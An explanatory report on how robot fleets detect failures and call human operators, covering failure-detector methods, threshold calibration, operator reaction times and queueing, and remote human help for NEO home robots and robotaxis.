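An operator can step in only after a person or a program detects that a robot is in trouble. In HELP, detecting trouble was largely the floor operator's job. To run a larger fleet with few people, a company needs software that does more of the monitoring. The software computes a warning score many times during a task, and when the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or alerts a person.

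### Where a warning can come from

One way to score a robot's need for help is to measure disagreement among policies. A team trains several copies of a policy on different random samples of the same demonstrations, then uses the variance between their commands as the score. The commands are similar in familiar situations and tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones.

Unfamiliar images are another sign that a robot may need help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which measures unfamiliarity with a pair of small networks. One has random parameters that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The networks' outputs differ more on images unlike those. However, a new tablecloth can also increase the difference, even if the policy works well with it.

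The policy's planned actions can also show that the robot may need help. A method called STAC compares two consecutive action chunks where they overlap in time. Its score rises if, for example, the previous chunk moves the gripper left at a certain moment and the new one moves it right. FIPER instead draws many chunks for the same image and measures their entropy, which is high when they scatter widely and low when they form tight clusters. If a robot can pass a vase on either side, its chunks vary a lot but form two tight clusters, so the low entropy correctly indicates that nothing is wrong. Drawing extra chunks takes time, and *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower.

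A detector can also learn from past failures. SAFE is a small network that takes as input a VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before they are converted into commands. It trains on successful and failed runs of many tasks. In some simulated tests, the features from failed runs fell in the same region whatever the task, which suggested that one detector could also work on tasks it was not trained on. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision.

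Finally, a separate vision-language model can monitor the camera images to check whether the task is progressing. According to Römer and colleagues, such models are slow and raise an alarm only once the error is visible.

### ThriftyDAgger's budget of calls

*ThriftyDAgger* combines policy disagreement with a learned estimate of failure. Disagreement alone can miss a familiar but difficult moment, such as lowering a ring over a peg, where the copies may agree and the robot still often fails. Another network therefore estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the policy will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, with later successes counting for less. The risk is

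Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The robot calls a person if either score is above its threshold. The user chooses a budget, such as 1 percent of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that this share of the states the policy has already visited score above it. The person keeps control until the risk falls below its median and the policy's commands closely match the person's. This stricter condition stops control from switching back and forth.

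In a simulated ring-and-peg task, the trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts on its own and in all 20 attempts when it could call a person. With help, a version without the disagreement score succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and one without the risk score succeeded in 18 of 20, but both versions had also trained on different corrections.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots doing this task. With three of the methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. Two of these, the earlier methods SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, signal when a network predicts that the policy's action differs too much from a person's. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and decided when to step in.

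| Method | Interventions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People therefore got more done when the robots called them than when they watched the robots constantly, at least when the calls were well chosen. With ThriftyDAgger, robots in the simulation stood idle for an average of 26 time steps, and nothing got worse while they waited. A real robot may not be able to wait that long, for example if it is holding a tilted pan.

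The budget also reflects how much time people have, not the level of danger. Q measures only whether the robot will reach its goal, so the risk score is low if the policy would still place the ring after hitting someone's hand. A harmless missed grasp can produce a high score.

### Setting a threshold with a known error rate

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that limits false alarms, meaning alarms during runs that would have succeeded. The simplest version works as follows:

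1. The robot completes n successful runs, and the computer records the highest warning score in each.
2. The computer sorts these scores from lowest to highest.
3. It uses the k-th score as the threshold, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. The highest score in the next successful run is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions around the 99 recorded scores. Five of those positions are above the 95th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. Many detectors, including SAFE and the one in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall as a task proceeds.

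This argument works for any score, even a random number, so the guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector will catch. A small calibration set can make the detector miss more of them. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score recorded. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 runs at this level and found that a single outlier could raise the threshold enough to hide many failures.

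The argument also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. A new kitchen, a different lamp or a reworded instruction can break this assumption. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions. SAFE raised more false alarms than the target allowed on three of five benchmarks when it was calibrated on some tasks and tested on others.

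One remedy is to calibrate the detector under altered conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate SAFE. With π0 on a real robot, F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

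A stricter kind of calibration covers missed failures too. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for a threshold that meets two targets with 90 percent confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught before they happen. If no threshold meets both, the method returns none, which happened in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. When it did return a threshold, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 percent of cases.

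Ordinary conformal calibration always gave a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71 percent of experiments on familiar tasks and at most 21 percent on new ones. These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees the target rate on average over many calibrations, but a company usually calibrates a robot once.

### How many failures do detectors catch, and how early?

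*SAFE* measures how often a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50 percent. On new tasks, the better of two versions averaged 78 percent across the simulated benchmarks, but no detector in the comparison got above 64 percent on a real robot arm.

FIPER raises an alarm only if the images stay unfamiliar and the actions stay scattered at the same time. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair, with single-task policies rather than VLAs. FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successful runs. On average, the alarm came 30 percent of the way through the maximum time allowed.

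Those figures come from a threshold without the conformal guarantee. With a threshold that had the guarantee, FIPER caught 72 percent of failures, wrongly flagged 16 percent of successes and raised the alarm 47 percent of the way through. The false alarm rate was still above the target of 1 to 10 percent, probably because many test runs used altered objects or starting positions.

An alarm 30 percent of the way through a run is late if the robot dropped the glass at 20 percent. Failed runs also tend to last longer, because a successful run ends when the task is done, so a detector can look accurate by measuring little more than elapsed time. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore scores detectors moment by moment. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure, using failure times that a Gemini model estimated from video.

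Their own detector, VLA-TuG, also reads a VLA's internal features. Unlike SAFE, it learns only from the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it detects signs of a coming failure rather than signs that the task has already failed. The table gives the percentage of failures caught in time on new tasks, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. An alarm that went off at random at the start of runs would average 20 percent.

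| Test on new tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE (LSTM version) | STAC | FailureSpot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-10 (simulated), π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| LIBERO-10 (simulated), GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 17.5 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-X (simulated), new task | 40.2 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 20.4 |
| LIBERO-X (simulated), new skill | 39.0 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| Real robot, new task | 25.8 | 25.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

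On the real robot, the newest detector was only slightly better than random alarms at giving warning on a new task. On familiar tasks it reached 47.6 percent. The real-robot figures are noisy because each threshold relied on only 12 to 14 successful runs. An alarm at the moment of failure also counts as timely, although a person would still need time to respond.

### Why most calls can be false alarms

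A detector with much better figures can still send people mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes, and a detector catches 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It catches 18 failures and misses two, but it also flags 49 of the 980 successful episodes, so only 18 of the 67 calls people receive are real.

The general formula is

P(failure | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

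where p is the share of episodes that fail, d is the share of failures caught and f is the false-alarm rate. In the example, the result is 27 percent. The next table applies FIPER's rates to the same 1,000 episodes, assuming they would carry over.

| Detector | Calls | Real failures among them | Failures missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example: 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 67 | 18 | 2 |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 361 | 18 | 2 |
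| FIPER, guaranteed threshold | 171 | 14 | 6 |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the detector's calls are false alarms. If only 0.2 percent of episodes failed, the detector in the example would still send about 52 calls, and only about two would be for real failures.

For the same reason, results from benchmarks with many failures can mislead. Podolinsky and colleagues guarantee that at least 58 to 71 percent of alarms are real, depending on the target. But about 58 percent of the episodes in that benchmark failed, so flagging every episode would match the lower figure. If the robot failed 2 percent of the time, the same detection and false-alarm rates would guarantee only that at least about 2 to 4 percent of alarms are real.

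### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

All these calculations count a finished task as a success, however the robot finished it. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores task completion and safety separately on 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has a goal and a safety rule, such as closing a jar before lifting it or fetching a cup without knocking anything over. A program checks the rule at every step using the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts, but it doesn't stop the robot, so a run can reach the goal and still break the rule.

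Four VLAs fine-tuned for these tasks broke a safety rule in between 6 and 21 percent of their successful runs. π0 and π0.5 each completed about 32 percent of tasks, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8 percent of all runs and π0.5 in 17.5 percent, so their success rates did not indicate which policy was safer.

A low violation rate can be just as misleading. Before fine-tuning, the policies kept to the rules in 78 to 83 percent of runs, but in at least half of those runs they never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate in two:

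share of runs with a violation = share of runs with contact × share of those with a violation

Fine-tuning π0.5 raised the share of runs with contact from 41 to 84 percent but cut the violation rate in those runs from 54 to 21 percent, so its overall violation rate fell from about 22 to 17.5 percent. Fine-tuning also lowered π0's violation rate in runs with contact, but the share of runs with contact grew so much that its overall rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 percent.

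Fine-tuning on 40 safe demonstrations per task raised the share of tasks completed safely from near zero to between 7.5 and 29.8 percent, depending on the model. But collecting more demonstrations of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task for two kinds of task. When fetching objects from clutter, the model broke no rules at any of these amounts, and more demonstrations mainly helped it finish. When putting objects in a cabinet, it almost never finished safely, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Every demonstration was a clean success, so the policy again had little to learn from about recovery.

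Stating the rule in the instruction gave mixed results. It made π0.5 safer with jars and less safe when handling stacked objects.

In matched tests on a real arm, success rates correlated strongly with the simulated ones (0.91), but violation rates did not (0.09), so the simulation did not predict how often the real robot would break a rule. A person had to score the real runs because the checking program needs information that only a simulator provides.

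These results show a gap in detectors like SAFE, which learn from runs labelled only as successes or failures. If a robot knocks over a glass and then finishes the task, the run is labelled a success. The detector therefore learns not to raise an alarm in such cases, and its developers would count any alarm as false.

### Failures that give no warning

Robots can most easily signal failures that disturb their own behaviour. On the real robot, SAFE raised alarms after the policy froze and after an object slipped out of the gripper. The delay usually does little harm when an arm has frozen over an empty table, but a person alerted after a glass has fallen can't prevent the damage.

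Confident mistakes are harder to detect. A policy may reach smoothly for the wrong cup in a familiar kitchen, with every copy of the policy in agreement and each plan consistent with the last. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-X, 37 percent of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object. On new tasks there, three detectors based mainly on planned actions, including STAC and FailureSpot, caught only 14 to 29 percent of failures in time, close to what random alarms would catch. VLA-TuG caught 39 to 47 percent, probably in part because it had learned from labelled failures and its input included the instruction as well as the images. It could still miss a mistake unlike any in its training data.

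Some dangers come from outside the policy. If a child reaches in from behind the arm, where the cameras can't see, nothing would cause these scores to rise. Stopping in time then depends on a separate sensor and a safety-rated stop that works whatever the policy does.

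## Can a person take over in time, and for how many robots?

After an alarm sounds, or an operator sees something wrong, the robot keeps moving until a command stops it. How far it moves in that time determines which accidents a remote operator can prevent.

### The time budget

The time between the start of a problem and the end of the motion has six parts:

t = t_detect + t_network + t_notice + t_understand + t_act + t_stop

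Software or a person first has to detect the problem. The network then carries pictures to the operator, who notices the alarm, works out what is happening and presses a button or moves a control. The network carries that command back to the robot, which then has to brake. t_network covers both network trips.

Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 0.5 metres a second, detection is instant, the network adds a delay of 0.25 seconds, and the operator needs 1 second to notice, understand and act. The hand travels 0.5 × 1.25 ≈ 0.6 metres before it starts to brake, which is most of the 75-centimetre reach of an ALOHA arm. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds another 6 centimetres. To keep the distance before braking under 10 centimetres, the hand would have to move at less than 8 centimetres a second, which is too slow for most paid work.

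One second is also optimistic. Researchers who study partly automated cars measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. With that average and the same network delay, the hand would travel about 1.5 metres. Many drivers take longer than this average, some much longer, so a system designed around it would leave them too little time.

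The driving figures are only a rough guide to how quickly a robot operator can take over. An operator who looks after several robots first has to find the one that needs help, whereas a driver is already at the controls of the right car. But pressing a stop button takes less thought than steering through traffic.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers took over better when a warning gave them somewhat more time than they needed, but worse when it came far too early. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

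### What delay does to control

Network delay holds up a stop command only once, but it holds up every correction when an operator steers a robot out of trouble. An operator who doesn't wait for the delayed video overshoots. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* describes how an instrument starts to swing back and forth around its target as delays grow.

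*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), from a data-collection team at Maniformer, measured in simulation how delay slows operators. Operators took about 13 seconds to move a robot's gripper to a target 2 centimetres across with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800. Cutting the total delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further benefit. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact times are uncertain.

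A robot can respond slowly even over a fast network. The same team found that some filters for smoothing the operator's movements take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but make the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds at certain speeds of movement. The only reliable measurement of the delay is from the operator's movement to the matching picture on the screen.

People seem to tolerate slightly more delay when driving a robot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with delays of 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which the researchers interpret as extra mental effort. People may be able to compensate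 for a short delay for a while by working harder.

In surgery, the target moves too. For *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues had 34 medical students, doctors and surgeons use a prototype surgical robot to work on objects on a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute. Passing six rings from one instrument to the other took 40.7 seconds with no delay, 51.2 seconds with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 58.7 seconds with 150. Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds, perhaps because people had slowed down at shorter delays to avoid them.

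Nankaku and colleagues conclude that delays of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable, partly because experienced robotic surgeons working with that delay were about as fast as beginners working without one. This standard is lenient because it allows the delay to slow an experienced surgeon to a beginner's speed, and the experienced group had only five members. Earlier experiments with stationary targets gave limits ranging from 200 to 500 milliseconds.

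Surgeons have nevertheless operated successfully over long distances. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports four consecutive operations between Asia and the Middle East, with an average delay of 164 milliseconds, in which the local surgeon never had to take over. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial, with 72 patients who needed prostate or kidney surgery. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and network delays averaged 20 to 48 milliseconds. The estimated chance of a successful operation was 2 percentage points higher with remote surgery, and the plausible range ran from 3 points lower to 15 points higher.

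The trial is good evidence that distance alone needn't make surgery worse over a fast, dedicated line. It is weaker evidence about taking over from a policy, because the remote surgeons controlled the instruments throughout and didn't have to notice an alarm or work out what a robot had been doing. Each operating room also had a second console, from which a local surgeon could finish the operation.

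### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. For example, someone who has watched a policy load 500 plates into a dishwasher correctly has little reason to look closely at the next one, whereas a person loading it by teleoperation has to look at every plate to guide the robot's movements.

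Attention fades quickly in such jobs. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a display for rare, brief signals. Their detection rate fell markedly within the first half hour, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the long debate over the cause. People may become worse at distinguishing signals from the background, or more reluctant to report them. If operators see a problem but hesitate, a stop they can use without penalty would help, but if they no longer see it, they need breaks or an alarm.

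Operators also seem to get bored on real shifts. In a small survey described in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, 43.8 percent of test operators in driverless taxis felt bored and tired after an hour.

Over-trust is a separate problem because it can affect people who are still working hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had supposedly already checked and marked. The robot marked the first 72 defects correctly but missed 5 of the last 24. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five defects, while those checking after the robot found 3.3 and so missed about twice as many.

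Both groups looked at nearly all of each board and didn't rush. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people who followed the robot took in less of what they saw. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the people working alone had already found dozens of defects. Either way, software that checks whether an operator's eyes are on the screen wouldn't have detected the problem.

An experiment with a real robot arm gave the opposite result. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people stood beside an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed it towards the right hole when necessary. For half of them, the arm headed for the right hole in 75 percent of 64 trials, and for the others in 25 percent. People missed 2.8 percent of the corrections that the better robot needed and 11.3 percent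 of those that the worse one needed. When the robot was about to succeed, people also corrected the better one more often than the worse one. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

The two results are compatible. Even the better arm failed a quarter of the time, so people had to keep paying attention, while the circuit-board robot made no mistakes until people had come to rely on it. A commercial robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks is more like the circuit-board robot, and probably worse for attention, because the operator may wait days for a failure.

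Waiting also slows reactions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and reactions were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest gaps than after the shortest. Accuracy stayed at about 90 percent throughout, although people blinked more often and for longer as time went on. But the researchers left out changes that got no response, about a tenth of the total, which would be the most serious failures for someone supervising a robot.

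Experience affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them help it once per tunnel. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who waited until the robot was closer to getting stuck because they knew it might free itself. Waiting avoids unnecessary work in an empty tunnel, but near a person it leaves the operator less time to take over.

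Skill takes a long time to build. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, six operators who worked continuously for five to seven weeks improved from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. The study did not measure how fast the skill fades. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people who rarely take over become less able to do so. A company can keep its operators in practice by giving each of them more robots as the robots need help less often, but the operators will then know less about what each robot was doing when it needed help.

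### Fan-out and the queue

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can serve. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes to help it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21. After helping one robot, the person has 10 minutes to help the other 20 for 30 seconds each before the first needs help again.

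This works only if the robots take turns. Real robots call at random, so some calls arrive together while at other times there are none. Suppose one person serves ten robots, each of which calls every 10 minutes on average. The person receives λ = 1 call a minute and can deal with μ = 2, so they are busy half the time. If both the gaps between calls and the length of each rescue vary at random, the average wait before help begins is

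W = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ) = 0.5 / (2 − 1) = 0.5 minutes

Half of the calls get an immediate answer, but 18 percent wait more than a minute. The formula slightly overestimates the waits, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another call. Correcting for this lowers the average wait to about 19 seconds. With the same correction, the average wait for the full 21 robots is about 95 seconds, and three or four robots are out of action at any moment.

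A robot hand moving at 0.5 metres a second would travel 15 metres during a 30-second wait for an operator. A robot therefore has to make itself safe before it joins the queue, and the operator's job is then to get it working again. False alarms also lengthen the queue, because the operator has to check each one.

Neglect time and interaction time also affect each other. *AURA* (2026) used 29 recorded scenarios to test shared control of robots moving through city streets. When the person kept control for longer at each takeover, takeovers became less frequent, but the total time under human control rose. A company that advertises only how rarely people take over its robots could therefore be leaving out much of the labour.

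### Ways to gain time

Shorter rescues reduce waiting more than the fan-out formula suggests. With ten robots, cutting each rescue from 30 seconds to 15 roughly doubles fan-out but cuts the average wait in the simple queue from 30 seconds to 5. Better controls can shorten a task by about this much. The Maniformer team timed operators as they picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when operators controlled every part of the robot with hand controllers, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and operators steered the base and head with their headsets.

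Operators also need to understand quickly what they are looking at. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying how operators divide their attention, cites evidence that poor interfaces raise workload and draw attention to the wrong things. Feng and colleagues point out that an operator judges the ground from incomplete, delayed video while the robot uses its own sensors, so they may reach different conclusions about whether a route is passable. Showing the robot's assessment next to the video would at least let the operator see when they differ.

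The robot could also show what it is about to do. A policy such as π0.7 already generates a picture of the next step's result, and displaying it before the arm moves would give a person time to object if the robot had chosen the wrong cup. There is little evidence so far that such advance notice makes operators more accurate. In the experiment with coloured shapes, some arms exaggerated their movements to reveal their goal early, but people were no better at predicting failures. Each version had only ten participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

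Assisted control avoids some of the effects of delay because the robot makes the rapid corrections itself. Gao and colleagues note that slow planning and fast contact correction can coexist in one system if their outputs stay consistent. This helps most during contact. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports the forces when experienced operators opened a door. With a stiff arm that followed their commands exactly, the force peaked at 120.5 newtons in one representative recording. With an arm that yielded to contact, it peaked at 34.6 newtons, a reduction no operator could have reacted quickly enough to make by hand.

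The robot also needs a fallback for when the link fails. In *TEAR* (2026), moderate data loss had little effect on simulated teleoperation, but severe loss lowered the success rate. The system therefore keeps a policy on the robot that can continue without the network. This is sensible for the task in that test, moving an orange. It is less sensible if the operator took over because the policy was doing something dangerous, in which case the robot should stop.

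In theory, pooling operators is the cheapest way to shorten the wait. If two people share the calls from 20 robots, the average wait falls from 30 seconds to 10, and with four people and 40 robots it is about 3 seconds. Each person is still busy half the time. These figures hold only if calls are independent, but a network fault or a change in packaging can make every robot call within the same minute. Pooled operators must also be able to help at sites they don't know.

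The most dependable approach is to choose tasks in which the robot has a fallback state, meaning a condition it can enter and hold without help until a person responds. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) studied automated laboratories where such states are common. Operators used a 3D mouse to finish an interrupted transfer of a glass vial, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial. A stopped arm over a laboratory bench usually endangers nobody, so a rescue can take minutes. Stopping isn't safe everywhere, though, because a machine such as an excavator may be holding a load in the air.

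### Which hazards leave enough time

An operator who supervises several robots at once can prevent harm that takes minutes to develop, if the robot has stopped safely and asked for help. Examples are a robot that can't identify a medicine bottle, one that has blocked a fire exit, and one that needs approval before cutting a duct. In these cases the robot needs the operator's judgement, and an average wait of 30 seconds does little harm.

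An operator who watches one robot continuously can also deal with some hazards that take several seconds to develop, such as a mobile robot heading slowly towards a staircase. Assigning an operator to each robot gives up the saving in labour, and it depends on the operator still paying attention late in the shift.

Hazards that unfold in less than about three seconds need a safety mechanism on the robot itself. A gripper closing on a finger, an excavator arm swinging towards a worker and a child stepping in front of a moving arm all leave less time than the average driver needed to take over, even without detection or network delays.

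## What do machines already in service show about remote human control?

Companies already rely on remote human help for robots in homes and for driverless cars on public roads. The evidence is much better for the cars, because the companies that run them have to report crashes to the US government and a senator has questioned them about their remote staff. Home robots are so new that most accounts of them come from demonstrations.

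### NEO, a home robot with a bookable operator

NEO is a humanoid household robot from the company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to deliver the first ones to homes in 2026. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes it as about 1.68 metres tall, soft-bodied and slow-moving.

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes 1X as saying that its NEO robot "works autonomously by default". For chores NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. This employee wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. Owners can also control their own NEO remotely with a phone and a headset.

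According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*, early customers must let 1X guide the robot remotely and collect data in their homes to train it. Customers can schedule the remote sessions, approve each takeover, mark areas as off limits and have parts of the picture blurred.

These controls protect privacy, but they make the operator less useful in an emergency. Outside a scheduled session, an operator may not be watching when NEO drops a pan. An operator who needs the owner's approval can't take over quickly if the owner is out, and blurring could hide something the operator needs to see. Protection against sudden accidents therefore has to come mainly from the soft body, the low speed and the robot's own software.

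Reporters have mostly seen human operators do the work. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in October 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Merritt. The operator was in another room of the same building, so the test is little evidence of how well someone could steer NEO over a home internet connection. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that week that the company hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". In November, *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) described a major gap between that goal and what NEO could do.

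A year later, in October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that NEO was on sale but still worked under the control of an operator in a headset. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* adds that 1X planned to deliver it by December and had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch. With deliveries planned so late in the year, there is little evidence yet from paying households, and no public figure for how much of NEO's work a person does.

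### Robotaxis: advice or driving?

Thousands of robotaxis carry passengers every day with support from remote staff, though they don't handle objects. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use these staff. Their answers show two approaches.

Most of the companies allow only remote assistance, but Tesla also lets remote staff drive in some circumstances. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists can give a truck information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' letters with later answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

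| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way network delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph recovery tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
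| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |

Waymo has by far the largest of these services. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Many of those cars are parked or charging, so each agent covers fewer moving cars than that ratio suggests. The fleet drives over four million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars would be moving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent.

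By the same figures, the cars could be getting help for at most about 6 percent of driving time, assuming each agent helps one car at a time. The real share is probably much lower, since agents would have to be busy constantly to reach that maximum. By this measure, Waymo's cars drive themselves nearly all the time, although the calculation can't show how often a trip would have failed without help.

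Agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when a scene is ambiguous, and the next available agent answers, usually within seconds. Some requests only require checking whether the car is clean, while others require suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. A specially trained team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

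The car's ability to reject bad advice is an important but limited safeguard. According to Markey's office, investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can check whether a suggested path would hit a cyclist its sensors have detected. It is less able to check a person's interpretation of a scene, because it requested help when it could not interpret the scene confidently itself.

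Remote advice is also of little help at high speed. A car going 65 miles an hour covers about 87 metres in three seconds, so it has to slow down or stop before an agent's answer can help. California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

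### What happened when Tesla's remote staff drove

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a rare last resort for moving a car that is stuck in a bad position. The remote driver can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits the speed to 10 miles an hour.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes of Tesla robotaxis under remote control. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, so a remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. In May, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour. A Tesla employee was on board in each of the first two crashes, and the one in the July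 crash reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*.

By November 2026, the number of Tesla robotaxi crashes with a remote operator driving had risen to five, out of 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025 (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote person driving.

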